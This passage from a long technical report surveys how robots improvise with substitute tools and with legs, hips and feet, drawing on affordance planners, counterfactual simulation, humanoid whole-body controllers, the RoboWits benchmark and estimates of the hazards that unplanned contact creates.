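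Such a plan depends on the description. If the text gives the dustpan's width but omits that it is made of soft silicone, the plan will be the same as for a rigid one, and the block may slide off when the dustpan bends. Softness also caused problems in the real tests, where the four-legged robot sometimes fell on a soft sofa.

Newer planners work from a camera image. In *GROW²* (Deng, Liu and Hsu, 2026), a vision-language model lists the objects in view and their parts. It then chooses a tool, where to hold it, which part of it to use and which part of the target that part should touch. For the block, these might be the dustpan, its handle, its front edge and the block's underside. Other vision models locate the parts in three dimensions. In 100 simulated scenes that called for pounding, cutting, lifting, sweeping or pouring, the system succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for an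 earlier system that also used a vision-language model to choose the tool and the contact points.

### Affordances in the weights of a VLA

A VLA usually makes no separate estimate of what an object or body part can do. Anything it has learned about brushes or blocks is mixed into its weights with everything else. It would probably move the gripper straight towards the wide block, since most demonstrations show grasping. Nobody could tell from the weights beforehand whether it would ever try the dustpan.

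In *AffordVLA*, Kong, Su and colleagues (2026) found that current VLAs spread their visual attention over whole objects and even the background. A robot can therefore identify a skillet correctly and still grasp it by the body instead of the handle. The researchers trained the network to bring its internal image features closer to those of a second model that picks out the relevant part. On a simulated benchmark, this beat the best earlier result by 20.5% in the easy setting and 12.8% in the hard one. The model in *AffordanceVLA* (2026) produces an explicit map of where to act, which changes with the instruction even when the image stays the same. A person can at least check such a map before the robot moves.

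Another way to find out what a VLA can do is to try it. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that a VLA comes with no description of which commands it can carry out, or when. In their system, LITEN, a vision-language model writes a plan, the VLA attempts it, and the vision-language model compares images from before and after each step. Its notes on what failed, and why, go into the prompt for the next plan. When told to put a green cube on a plate, the VLA put a can of green beans there instead, and the next plan used the can. Another note recorded that a sponge was too wide for the gripper. With the block, LITEN would probably fail once, note the width and then plan to use the dustpan.

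The VLA still has to be able to handle a dustpan. In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations of moving a key ring, cutting sand and lifting a plate with various tools. It succeeded in 22.0% of attempts with the tools from the demonstrations and in 4.7% with new ones.

### Counterfactual tests in simulation

A robot can also work out why a familiar tool succeeds and look for the same properties elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues, whose robot used a selfie stick to pull in a distant object, start from one tool that the robot can already use, such as a toy hockey stick. Their method has five steps:

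1. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the stick and the scene from images.
2. A vision-language model, ChatGPT-5.2, lists properties that could make or break the task. It does this ten times, and the six properties with the most votes go forward.
3. A shape editor makes versions of the stick that differ in one property only. Mass is changed in the simulator instead.
4. The robot's pulling skill runs on each version in simulation. A property counts as causal if changing it changes whether the skill succeeds.
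5. The simulator tries combinations of the causal properties to find the ranges in which the skill works. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so it helps to have discarded the irrelevant properties first.

For pulling, the causal properties were the length and diameter of the shaft, the length and angle of the blade, and the mass. The blade's thickness and width made almost no difference. The method needed 120 generated tools, while earlier systems had trained on 600 to 18,000.

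To judge a new object, the robot takes a single depth image of it. The software then reshapes its model of the hockey stick, one causal property at a time, to match the new object as closely as it can. It measures the mismatch with the Chamfer distance. If P and Q are the two sets of surface points, this is

d(P, Q) = ½ × (average distance from each point in P to the nearest point in Q) + ½ × (average distance from each point in Q to the nearest point in P)

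If the closest match lies within the working ranges, the object qualifies. The robot transfers the points to hold and to touch from the reshaped stick to the nearest points on the object. An image doesn't show mass, so the robot lifts the object, calculates its mass from the load on the joints, and stops if the object is too heavy.

Suppose the arm has learned to lift wide blocks with a broad spatula. Simulation would probably show that blade width, front-edge thickness and handle length all matter. The dustpan would fall within the acceptable range for all three, but the brush would fail because it has no thin edge to slide under the block. The arm would choose the dustpan even if nobody had ever shown it one.

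Akbulut and colleagues measured what share of the suitable tools each method ranked at the top. They also compared their method with ChatGPT-5.2, which chose from an image. As a check, they ran full models of all the candidate tools in the simulator.

| Task | Counterfactual method | ChatGPT-5.2 alone | Full models of every tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling in an object | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| Stepping up to reach a shelf | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |
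| Scooping sweets | 40% | 0% | 50% |

Methods that used only images often ranked crowbars highly, although the crowbars were too heavy for the arm. Scooping was difficult even with full models of the tools, so better shape information alone would not solve it.

The method has several weak points. The vision-language model failed to propose about 4% of the causal properties, so those could not be tested. The shape editor could not make about 14% of the proposed changes. The matching step can fail on hollow objects. When the software stretched a solid box to fit an open table, for example, it got the height wrong. The method also leaves out friction, because measuring it would take extra handling. It misjudged two of 24 objects because the simulator did not capture how a toy shoe bends or how a metal spoon's mass is distributed. It would probably misjudge a silicone dustpan too, since the dustpan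 has the same outline as a rigid one. Better data on soft objects may help. *ToolDex* (2026), a collection of recordings of people repurposing objects as tools, includes labels for how things deform.

Zhou and colleagues combined simulated tests with a vision-language-action model (VLA). An AI agent running GPT-6 Astra rebuilds the new tool in simulation, picks a part that might work and tests it. When a hooked tool had to lift a ring, one candidate position missed the ring and another let it slide off. The agent then found that a nearly level stretch near the tip held it. The agent sends the VLA 12 numbers that describe the position and direction of the chosen part.

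In simulation, the agent's choices worked 86.1% of the time. On the real robot, they raised the VLA's success rate with new tools from 4.7% to 35.3%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 25.0% of the time when it controlled the arm without the VLA. When people supplied the description of the tool, the VLA's success rate reached 47.3%. Even with good information about the tool, more than half the attempts failed, which suggests that carrying out the movement is now at least as hard as predicting what the tool can do.

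### What is possible and what is permitted

These methods predict whether a robot can achieve a stated effect, and mostly ignore whatever else the movement does. LITEN once had a robot place a toy egg on a sponge. The step succeeded, but the egg knocked off a cylinder that the robot had put there earlier. The vision-language model's notes described the accident correctly, but the planner used them poorly. SayCan's training rewarded a skill if two of three people watching the video agreed that the robot had followed the instruction. In the scooping experiment, lifting any sweets counted as a success, even if the tool spilled the rest.

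If the dustpan's handle swings into the glass of water on the way to the bowl, the block still lands in the bowl, so the estimated chance of success stays at 0.6. A second estimate, P(glass falls | dustpan, scoop), would account for the risk to the glass, but as with a penalty in a reward, the designer would have to think of the glass to include it.

Even if a robot could forecast side effects perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which ones were acceptable before it was allowed to use the dustpan. These prediction methods estimate E, the effects a robot can produce, but do not include D, the functions whose risks somebody has assessed. As the estimates improve, a robot will find more uses outside D.

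Language models give planners some sense of what is acceptable. If a robot has no knife, Deng and colleagues want it to cut a cake with a plate rather than a dustpan, although the two have similar edges, presumably for hygiene. A planner with the same preference might not use the dustpan if the bowl held salad. But in SayCan's formula, a high enough chance of success would outweigh this preference, just as enough reward outweighs a penalty, so forbidding the dustpan would require a separate check.

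## Legs, hips and feet used as hands

A robot whose software predicts that a foot could open a door still has to keep its balance while opening it. The leg normally helps hold up the body, so the controller must shift that weight to the other legs while the foot works. Researchers managed this first on four-legged robots, which can lift one foot and still stand on three.

### Three legs stand and one works

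The Unitree Go1 is a small four-legged robot without an arm, and on all fours its body is only half a metre off the ground. In *Legs as Manipulator*, Cheng, Kumar and Pathak (2023) had it press wheelchair-access buttons on walls. A single policy that learns to walk, climb and press tends to get stuck on a mediocre solution, so they trained two policies separately in simulation. The first followed speed commands and learned to rear up against a wall by practising on slopes that gradually steepened to vertical. Without the gentler slopes, it walked to the wall and stopped. The second moved one front foot along an arc to a chosen point while the other legs kept the robot balanced.

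A behaviour tree, which works like a checklist of steps, switched between the two policies. The researchers built it from one human demonstration. It marked a step complete when the camera image was similar enough to the image from the same moment in the demonstration. The robot climbed a wall, pressed a button 0.95 metres up and walked out through the door.

In one test the researchers pulled the robot off the wall before it could press. A behaviour tree without further checks would go on to the pressing step, and the joints would move in "unpredictable and unsafe" ways, because the pressing policy had never been trained from that position. The full tree checked the body's tilt first and sent the robot back to climb again.

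Arm, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Pedipulate*, trained a single policy for a larger robot, ANYmal D. Its task was to bring the right front foot to a target point, and the main reward was

reward = 15 × exp(−‖r − r*‖ / 0.8)

Here r is the position of the foot and r* is the target, both in metres, so a foot 10 centimetres from the target still gets 88% of the maximum. Penalties applied to fast joint movement, high torque, jerky commands and leg collisions, with a large penalty if the body hit something. No term referred to a door or a button, or specified how the other three legs should move.

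At first, the training program set only targets that the robot could reach without stepping. Whenever the average error fell below 6 centimetres, the program extended the target area by 20 centimetres to the front and to each side. Once targets were out of reach, the policy learned to walk on three legs with the fourth held up. Training took five and a half hours on one graphics card.

An operator then chose the targets with a joystick or on a screen. The robot pushed down a door handle and walked through, holding the door open with its foot. It pulled a fridge open using only the friction of its foot, pressed a button 1.25 metres up and pushed a 2.6-kilogram box aside. It also hooked its foot through the strap of a 2.0-kilogram backpack and carried it to a box. Arm and colleagues report loads of more than 2.0 kilograms (about 20 newtons) at the foot. The steady force on the feet in training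 had never exceeded 12 newtons, so anyone judging by the training settings would have underestimated what the leg could carry.

In both projects a person picked the foot and the job, so the controller was not repurposing anything, but the experiments show how much a leg can do besides walking. In later work, software makes some of these choices. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) compares three rules for where on an object the foot should push, with 50 trials each, and choosing the point nearest the foot worked best. In *Mobile Pedipulation for Object Sliding via Hierarchical Control* (2026), a two-legged robot with wheels on its legs, built by Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, fetched a 1-kilogram object from under a desk and slid a 4-kilogram one 23 centimetres.

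### Helix 02

Many humanoids use a task model to move the arms and a separate controller to keep the legs under the body. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that for a foot to handle objects too, the task model needs a way to pass that goal to the leg controller. Whole-body control, in which one system commands all the joints together, makes this possible.

Helix 02, which Figure introduced in January 2026, has three layers:

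- System 2 is the slowest. It interprets the scene and the instruction, and outputs a list of numbers that represents a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter.
- System 1 takes that goal along with images from the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the state of the body. It outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second.
- System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

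System 0 therefore makes about five corrections for each new target. If the robot's hip meets resistance from a stiff drawer, System 0 can start to adjust the legs before System 1 sends a new target.

Figure trained System 0 on over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, converted to the robot's joints. It did this entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 copies of the simulation in parallel. It rewarded the network for following the recordings, with no separate rewards for walking, crouching or reaching. The network has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

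The first Helix controlled only the upper body, so it could not have used a hip or a foot. In Helix 02, one network outputs targets for both the legs and the fingers. In Figure's film, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions. The hip push described earlier comes from this film, in which the robot also lifts the dishwasher door with its foot while its hands are full. The Decoder notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. In a later Figure film, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the robot stands on one leg and presses a bin pedal with the other foot.

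### Copied or composed

The hip push may have been copied from people, or the controller may have devised it because the hands were full and the hip was near. Tangermann takes the first view in *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*, treating the hip and foot movements as human-like flourishes and as evidence of the motion-capture data behind them.

That can only be part of the explanation. System 0 learned from the motion recordings, but it receives no camera images, so it cannot locate a drawer. The push must have started in the layers above it, and Figure has not described the demonstrations that trained those layers. However, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure trained earlier versions of Helix on data from the places where they would work. Figure also says that Helix 02 learned its bedroom skills,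 including the bin pedal, "just by adding new data". Somebody probably recorded a hip closing a drawer, perhaps the same drawer.

Figure says the robot does this when its hands are occupied. People also bump drawers shut mainly when they are carrying something, so the policy could have learned both the movement and when to use it by copying people.

Three systems from October 2026 are more informative because their developers describe where each contact came from. The first, *Workhorse* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), recorded one person with trackers on the chest, hands and feet. One network learned to predict where those five parts should go next, and another learned to move a Unitree G1 humanoid accordingly. The robot put two boxes on a shelf by hand and kicked a third onto the bottom shelf. It also toppled a 14-kilogram suitcase by pressing a leg against its base, then climbed onto the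 suitcase.

The robot clearly copied its use of the foot from a person, since the system's targets are the recorded positions of that person's feet. But it also recovered from shoves and kicks, even though nobody had pushed the person during recording. In a simulated copy of the room, it finished the box task in 77% of episodes, and in 64% when the simulator pushed it regularly.

In the second system, the choice of body part was left open. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PanTact*, put touch-sensing patches on people's forearms and knees. From these recordings a policy learned to predict where and when something should touch an object, but not which part of the robot should do it. A second program then moved the robot to reduce

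d(p, q) = −T log Σ exp(−d_b(p, q) / T)

In this formula, p is the point to touch, q is the set of joint angles, and d_b is the distance from p to body part b. The sum runs over a list of candidate parts, and T, set to 2 centimetres, smooths the result. When one part is much closer than the others, d is roughly the distance to that part. Every part has equal weight, so a foot and a knee at the same distance are interchangeable.

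The people in the recordings swept objects into a bin with a forearm and closed the cabinet with the left knee. The G1 copied the task, but its controller composed the way to do it. The robot also swept with its wrist or the side of its gripper, and closed the cabinet with either knee or a foot. It scored 90.63% over 16 runs, with half credit for a cabinet left less than half shut.

In the third, described in *Whole-Body Dexterity* (Mc Gartoll, Dang and colleagues, 2026), software searched for ways to hold an object between a G1's arms and torso. It used no human examples, and kept 2.51 million holds that stayed stable in simulation. The robot then learned, through reinforcement learning, to move objects from one hold to another, for example from its chest to under one arm. A person in a motion-capture suit indicated the rough movement and the learned policy corrected it. This worked in 45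 of 50 real trials, compared with 9 when the robot followed the person's movements directly.

Movements produced by all three methods would look much alike on film, so Figure's video cannot show which one explains the robot's use of its hip. Figure could search its demonstrations for hips touching drawers. If it found any, it could retrain without them and see whether the push disappears. An outsider could raise the drawer to elbow height. A robot that had copied one movement would probably swing its hip and miss, while one that composed its movements might use an elbow. This test is weaker, because a large enough collection of recordings would also contain people using their elbows.

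Fox reports that Helix 2.5, which Figure released in September 2026, completed 56% of its attempts at tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels in 30 homes where Figure had collected no data. The rooms and objects were new, but the score does not show which body parts the robot used.

On present evidence, the robot probably copied the hip push and worked out the balance and timing on the spot. This matters for assessing its risks, because someone can list the contacts a robot might copy by going through the recordings. A controller like PanTact's could use any surface of any part on its list of candidates, although an engineer can remove parts from that list.

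### What changes physically

A leg used as an arm has fewer ways to do the same task. According to *Physical AI*, the G1 has seven joints in each arm and six in each leg. Fixing the position and orientation of a hand or foot takes six numbers, so an arm has one spare joint and can move its elbow while the hand stays still. A leg has no spare joint, so any extra freedom has to come from shifting the pelvis, which the supporting leg has to keep steady.

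Leg motors are also much stronger than arm motors, because they have to carry the body. According to Fox, Figure's current robot, Figure 03, weighs 61 kilograms and can carry 20. When it stands on one leg with a full load, that leg supports about 795 newtons. Each arm supports about 98 newtons if the two share the load equally, so the leg bears roughly eight times as much.

Balance limits how much of that strength the robot can put into a steady sideways push. Suppose it pushes a drawer at a height of 0.9 metres, and the far edge of its stance is 10 centimetres from the point below its centre of mass. It starts to tip when the push exceeds 61 × 9.8 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 66 newtons. It can push harder by leaning in, but then it may fall forward if the drawer suddenly gives way.

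A bump avoids this limit because the moving body supplies the force. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so at a given speed it is proportional to the moving mass. If 3 kilograms move with a hand and 40 with a hip (invented figures), at half a metre per second the hand carries about 0.4 joules and the hip 5.

The robot also senses less with its legs, hips and feet than with its hands. Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, but Figure lists no touch sensors in the hips or feet among its inputs. A robot can estimate contact forces from the load on its joints, as ANYmal does, but in a leg that load also includes the weight of the body.

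Recordings of people are little help because they show movement but not force. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* makes this point when it argues for touch sensors over large areas of the body. The patches in PanTact measured how hard people pressed, but the policy learned only whether there was contact and where. To make the G1 press, Xu and colleagues set the target slightly inside the object, at a depth equal to the desired force divided by an assumed stiffness. Arm and colleagues' operator pressed the wall button in much the same way.

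Pressing like this depends on knowing where the surface is. To press with 20 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the robot sets its target 2 centimetres behind the predicted surface. If the cabinet door is 3 centimetres closer than predicted, the target is 5 centimetres behind the door's actual surface and the force rises to about 50 newtons. PanTact limits how far the target can be from the predicted surface, but this doesn't correct an error in the prediction, and the G1 had no sensor on its knee to detect one.

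A foot being used as a hand also can't support the robot. A four-legged robot that raises one foot still stands on three, but a humanoid stands on only one. A hip push can leave both feet on the floor, so lifting the dishwasher door with a foot was riskier for Helix 02 than pushing with a hip. If someone had bumped into the robot during the lift, the foot it needed for a recovery step would have been under the door.

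Controllers usually resolve such conflicts in favour of balance, which makes them somewhat worse at the task. Hu and colleagues rewarded accurate hand positions relative to the room but foot positions only relative to the torso, so that the robot could step wherever it needed to. It still fell in 15% of simulated episodes with pushes, compared with 1% without. PanTact sometimes left the cabinet partly open because reaching the contact point would have unbalanced the robot. Mc Gartoll and colleagues generated holds that also used the legs, but left these holds out of training because the robot would have had to learn balance and walking at the same time. They suggest bracing a heavy box on a knee as future work.

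## How well current robots improvise with hands and tools

Robots manipulate objects mostly with hands and grippers, and most of the evidence about improvisation comes from these. That evidence seems to conflict. Company demonstrations show robots using tools in ways nobody taught them, but even the best robot policies fail more than half the time on benchmarks built to test this ability.

### The banana and the dustpan

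The most striking demonstration appears in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026 by the robotics company Generalist. GEN-1.5 is a neural network that takes in the last 30 seconds of video, along with other sensor readings, and outputs robot movements. Generalist trained it for more than eight months on recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories. The company then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further for one job) on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl.

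The robot was given no instructions in words. When it had a banana instead of the brush, it swept the block with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl instead of sweeping.

The five minutes of fine-tuning data contained no dustpan used this way. Generalist also ran a language search over 1,891,392 scenes from the earlier training, and the closest matches were little like the task. Such a search can miss a scene whose description leaves out the relevant detail. Generalist said in July 2026 that its recordings also include metal spatulas and scrapers, so the robot may have combined kinds of contact it had already learned.

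The banana is a clear case of repurposing. The dustpan is less clear, because dustpans are roughly meant for picking things up off a surface, although the robot changed its method much more in that case.

Other examples in the post involve no tool. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed it, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. When a Lego brick stuck to its fingertips, it pulled the brick off with its other hand. Some copies of the model, fine-tuned only to place one block in one bowl, went on to sort blocks by colour. The unrequested sorting was harmless on a test bench. When Generalist introduced the previous model, GEN-1, in April 2026, it said such behaviours can be a strength but "at times a liability".

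Generalist gives no success rate for any of these behaviours, so their reliability is unknown. Its figures are for ordinary short tasks, such as opening jars and zips. Across ten of these tasks, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after seeing one example, and 83% of the time after brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task.

### Light fine-tuning and improvisation

Fine-tuning proceeds in gradient steps, in which the training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task, while GEN-1.5 needs one to ten. Generalist reports that improvisation is stronger with fewer steps, and the copy that moved the paper off the bowl had received only one.

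The company's tentative explanation is that a lightly adapted model stays closer to what it learned in its long initial training, so it has a wider range of behaviours to draw on when a scene differs from the demonstrations. Ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, while fine-tuning GEN-1 to use a new end effector changed them by 2.5% to 11.4%.

This is plausible, but the post gives no counts to show how steep the effect is. Alternatively, a lightly trained model may improvise more because it probably carries out the demonstrated movement less accurately and so gets into more unfamiliar situations. To separate the two explanations, Generalist could fine-tune copies of the model for one, ten, a hundred and a thousand steps, start each copy in the same scene with the same banana, and count how often it improvises.

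Light fine-tuning seems to make robots less reliable. After one fine-tuning step on one minute of data, GEN-1.5 succeeded 66.5% of the time on a task it had not trained on before. GEN-1 had about an hour of robot data for each task and reached 99% on several of them, including packing blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a robot that picks up new jobs in seconds will depart from its examples more often than one trained hard for a single job, which will mostly repeat what people showed it. Buyers who want one machine for many jobs will tend to choose the robot that learns quickly.

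GEN-1 still improvised after intensive training. When a washer slipped in its grip as it sorted car parts, it sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, pushed it partway into a slot to get a better hold, or used its other hand. In another test, Generalist replaced GEN-1's end effector mid-task. The model, which had trained on about 9,000 end-effector variations, found a new way of moving to reach the same goal.

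### Blocking the obvious solution

To measure improvisation, researchers have to create situations that call for it and count the results. In *RoboWits*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation with a two-armed robot. They built 30 "seed" tasks with no straightforward solution and expanded them to 200 by changing the scene while keeping the goal. The results below come from the November 2026 version.

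In one seed task, a cube lies at the bottom of a container too narrow for the gripper, and the robot has to put the cube on a green patch. It can lift the container and pour the cube out. AI agents then proposed three kinds of change:

- A *pivot* blocks the current solution and adds an object that allows another. For example, the container no longer moves, but there is a long spoon with a small head. In another version the cube floats, and there is a cup of water to pour in.
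- A *trap* adds an object that looks useful but isn't, such as a spoon too large for the opening.
- An *add* puts irrelevant objects on the table, such as a lemon, a wrench or a television remote.

Another agent checked every proposal and rejected those with an easy shortcut. Three people then tried a random sample of 60 tasks by remote control and solved all of them, in about two attempts on average.

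The main results cover ten of the 30 task families. The researchers fine-tuned two VLAs from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, on 50 human demonstrations of each seed task. They trained a third policy, ACT, from scratch on the same demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, received the same camera images and instructions with no fine-tuning. The last row of the table is for GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, which only had to plan. It received every object's location, and the simulator counted every movement it chose as successful.

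| Policy | Seed tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no fine-tuning | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| π0 | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| π0.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| ACT | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o as planner, perfect movements | 60.8% | 44.4% |

The fine-tuned policies had 50 trials on each seed task and 20 on each changed one. Astra had only 10 and 5, respectively, because of cost. Its lead over the VLAs is too large to be luck, but its drop on changed tasks is less certain. With 100 seed trials, chance alone gives the 35.0% a standard error of nearly four percentage points, and the drop is only 7.3 points.

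The whole drop comes from two families, covering a pot with the right lid and getting a lemon out of a narrow gap, where Astra fell from 60% to 20%. In three others it did better on the changed tasks, including the cube in the container, where it rose from 10% to 24%. This can happen when a change that blocks one solution makes an easier one possible.

The VLAs hardly ever succeeded when they had to improvise. With one irrelevant object on the table, π0 succeeded 13.3% of the time, about the same as on the seed tasks. Its success rate fell to 6.4% with traps and 2.0% with pivots, which are the only changes that force the robot to find a new method.

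Lin and colleagues also watched 100 failed trials with pivots and traps. In 63% of the pivot failures and 70% of the trap failures, the robot was attempting something that could never have worked, such as repeatedly pushing an object fixed to the table. It had the right idea but carried it out badly in only 6% of the pivot failures and 12% of the trap failures.

The researchers caution that low scores may reflect missing practice as well as poor reasoning. A robot may choose a hopeless method because it lacks the skill that the better one requires. The VLAs trained only on successful seed demonstrations, and some changed tasks need a movement, such as scooping water, that never appears in those demonstrations. The other stated limits are that the simulator cannot perfectly reproduce contact and is slow with soft materials.

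Tests on a real robot showed the same pattern. With 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks, π0 succeeded in 30%, 15% and 35% of trials on the original tasks, and in 12%, 3% and 4% on the changed versions. Its scores on the original tasks were 7 to 9 percentage points higher than in simulation, so the simulated scores probably understate what the hardware can do.

GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in movement. One task is to balance a ball on a pole by stacking three rings around the pole, so that the top ring forms a cup. GPT-4o planned this correctly every time, while Astra, which had to see the scene and move the arms itself, never managed it. Astra often ignored the rings and tried to put the ball directly on the pole. But planning is also hard, since GPT-4o failed more than half of the changed tasks even with perfect movements.

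### The right object, the wrong part

Text problems involve no movement. Qian and colleagues made about 14,000 of them from their catalogue of possible uses, which helped to show how large the set E is. Each problem describes a situation and several objects, with the properties of every part. The model has to name an object, the part to use and how to use it. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp, so a model that picks the key but proposes to cut with its round head has chosen the wrong part.

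On average, the ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 62% and 26%, while GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 18%. When a model chose the right part, a separate AI judge scored its explanation. Proposed actions averaged 3.6 out of 5 for feasibility but only 3.2 for whether they rested on the part's actual properties, so the models often proposed something sensible without identifying why it would work.

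In a variant closer to a robot's situation, the models had to request each object's description instead of receiving all the descriptions at once. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on a sample of the problems. It typically answered after two or three turns, and when its answer was entirely wrong, it had examined the correct object in only 8.3% of cases.

The models in this test were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are a poor guide to what a robot's planner can do now. Another weakness is the answer key, because GPT-5.2 helped write the catalogue and the problems, and each problem has only one accepted answer. When the AI judge compared wrong answers with the official one, it preferred the official one more than 95% of the time,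 but it had read the official justification.

Newer models can still make the same kind of mistake with a robot's hands. RoboColiseum tested four language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated robot tasks. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. All four models did worse than a specialised robot policy on general handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

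Because of this sort of error, a robot may well pick up a sensible substitute for a missing tool and then press with the wrong edge or hold it where it will slip.

### Language models driving a humanoid

A robot can improvise with a tool only if it is dexterous enough to use one. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test of such dexterity on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. The benchmarking firm gave each language model five practice attempts at each of ten tasks. The model kept only the notes and code it had written, then made ten scored attempts in rooms it had not seen.

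OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Three of the tasks involve assembly or tools. In one, the robot fits a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, which GPT-6.2 Astra did every time. In the other two, it pours water from a kettle through a coffee dripper or into plant pots. The models did much worse at two ordinary chores. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

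In all ten tasks the objects serve their normal purpose, so the test measures a skill that improvisation depends on but provides little evidence about improvisation itself. Success also depends only on the result. To pass the plant task, the robot must give every pot at least 60 millilitres and spill no more than 20%. A robot that carried the kettle between its forearms could score just as well as one that used its hands. A record of which surfaces touched each other would show whether any of the models did something like this.

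What a model can improvise also depends partly on which commands engineers let it send to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained in advance. In RoboWits, Astra commanded gripper positions, and software worked out the joint angles.

Specialised robot models are similarly uneven. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that DeepMind's own figures for the model's July 2026 predecessor still showed robots slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. The predecessor succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion tasks with grippers, but only 32% of the time at a dustpan task with multi-fingered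 hands. Both appear to be ordinary uses of the equipment, so the figures measure skill, not improvisation.

Any of these scores may soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of their tasks on which the leading policy succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Language models now hold the top two places in the paper's overall ranking.

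In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot tests admits he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could achieve. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight. Some improvised uses presumably don't require force sensors either, in which case a robot could press a tool against something without measuring how hard.

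### How often unplanned uses will occur

The demonstrations and the benchmark scores are compatible, partly because a film of a robot sweeping with a banana shows that the behaviour can happen, while a benchmark score is an average over situations that somebody chose. Lin and colleagues chose hard situations, in which the obvious method fails and no easy shortcut exists. Generalist's robot had an easier problem, because many rigid, hand-sized objects can push a small block into a bowl. Kitchens and workshops probably contain more problems like that one than like those in RoboWits.

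The training also differed, as Lin and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for 100,000 steps, at least 10,000 times as many as GEN-1.5 received. If Generalist is right about light fine-tuning, some of π0's trouble with changed tasks came from the fine-tuning, which made it stick to the demonstrated solutions. Astra, which was not fine-tuned on the demonstrations, lost about a fifth of its success, while π0 lost nearly a third. That fits the explanation, but Astra is also a much stronger model. Running RoboWits on copies of one VLA with different amounts of fine-tuning would be a fairer test.

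A failed attempt still brings a tool or gripper into contact with something, so the success rate isn't the most important number for safety. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 robots each do 50 tasks a day, the usual method is unavailable in 1% of tasks, and the robots try something unplanned in half of those. That makes 250 unplanned uses a day. At Astra's 27.7% success rate, about 69 would succeed and 181 would fail. A better model would turn more of the failures into successes, but it would probably also attempt more unplanned uses.

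Robots that notice their failures can try again, which raises both numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, calculate the chance that a step eventually succeeds as

p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here p is the chance that one attempt works, k is the number of attempts allowed, and α is the chance that the robot judges the outcome correctly. r is the chance that it tries again after an attempt, including when it mistakes a success for a failure. With p at 27.7% and five attempts, p* is 80% if the robot always judges correctly and 60% if it judges correctly 85% of the time.

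That overstates the benefit, because the formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of working. Astra's 27.7% averages tasks it nearly always solves with tasks it never solves, and repetition doesn't help with the latter. Applying the formula to each of the ten families separately, assuming perfect judgement, gives an average of about 57%. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot may keep failing if it repeats the same movement, but can improve its chances by working out what went wrong.

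A robot with a low benchmark score can therefore still make frequent unplanned contact. In the simple version of the calculation, with perfect judgement and five attempts allowed, the robot averages 2.9 attempts per task, of which 2.1 fail. If it behaves like the VLAs in RoboWits, in many of those failures it will be pushing on something that cannot move.

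## How a new use creates a hazard

When a robot pushes on something that will not move, almost all the electrical power supplied to its motor turns into heat. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, but the heating in its windings is proportional to the current squared, so pushing twice as hard heats the motor four times as fast. If engineers chose the motor for short movements through the air, it can burn out or scorch whatever is touching its housing.

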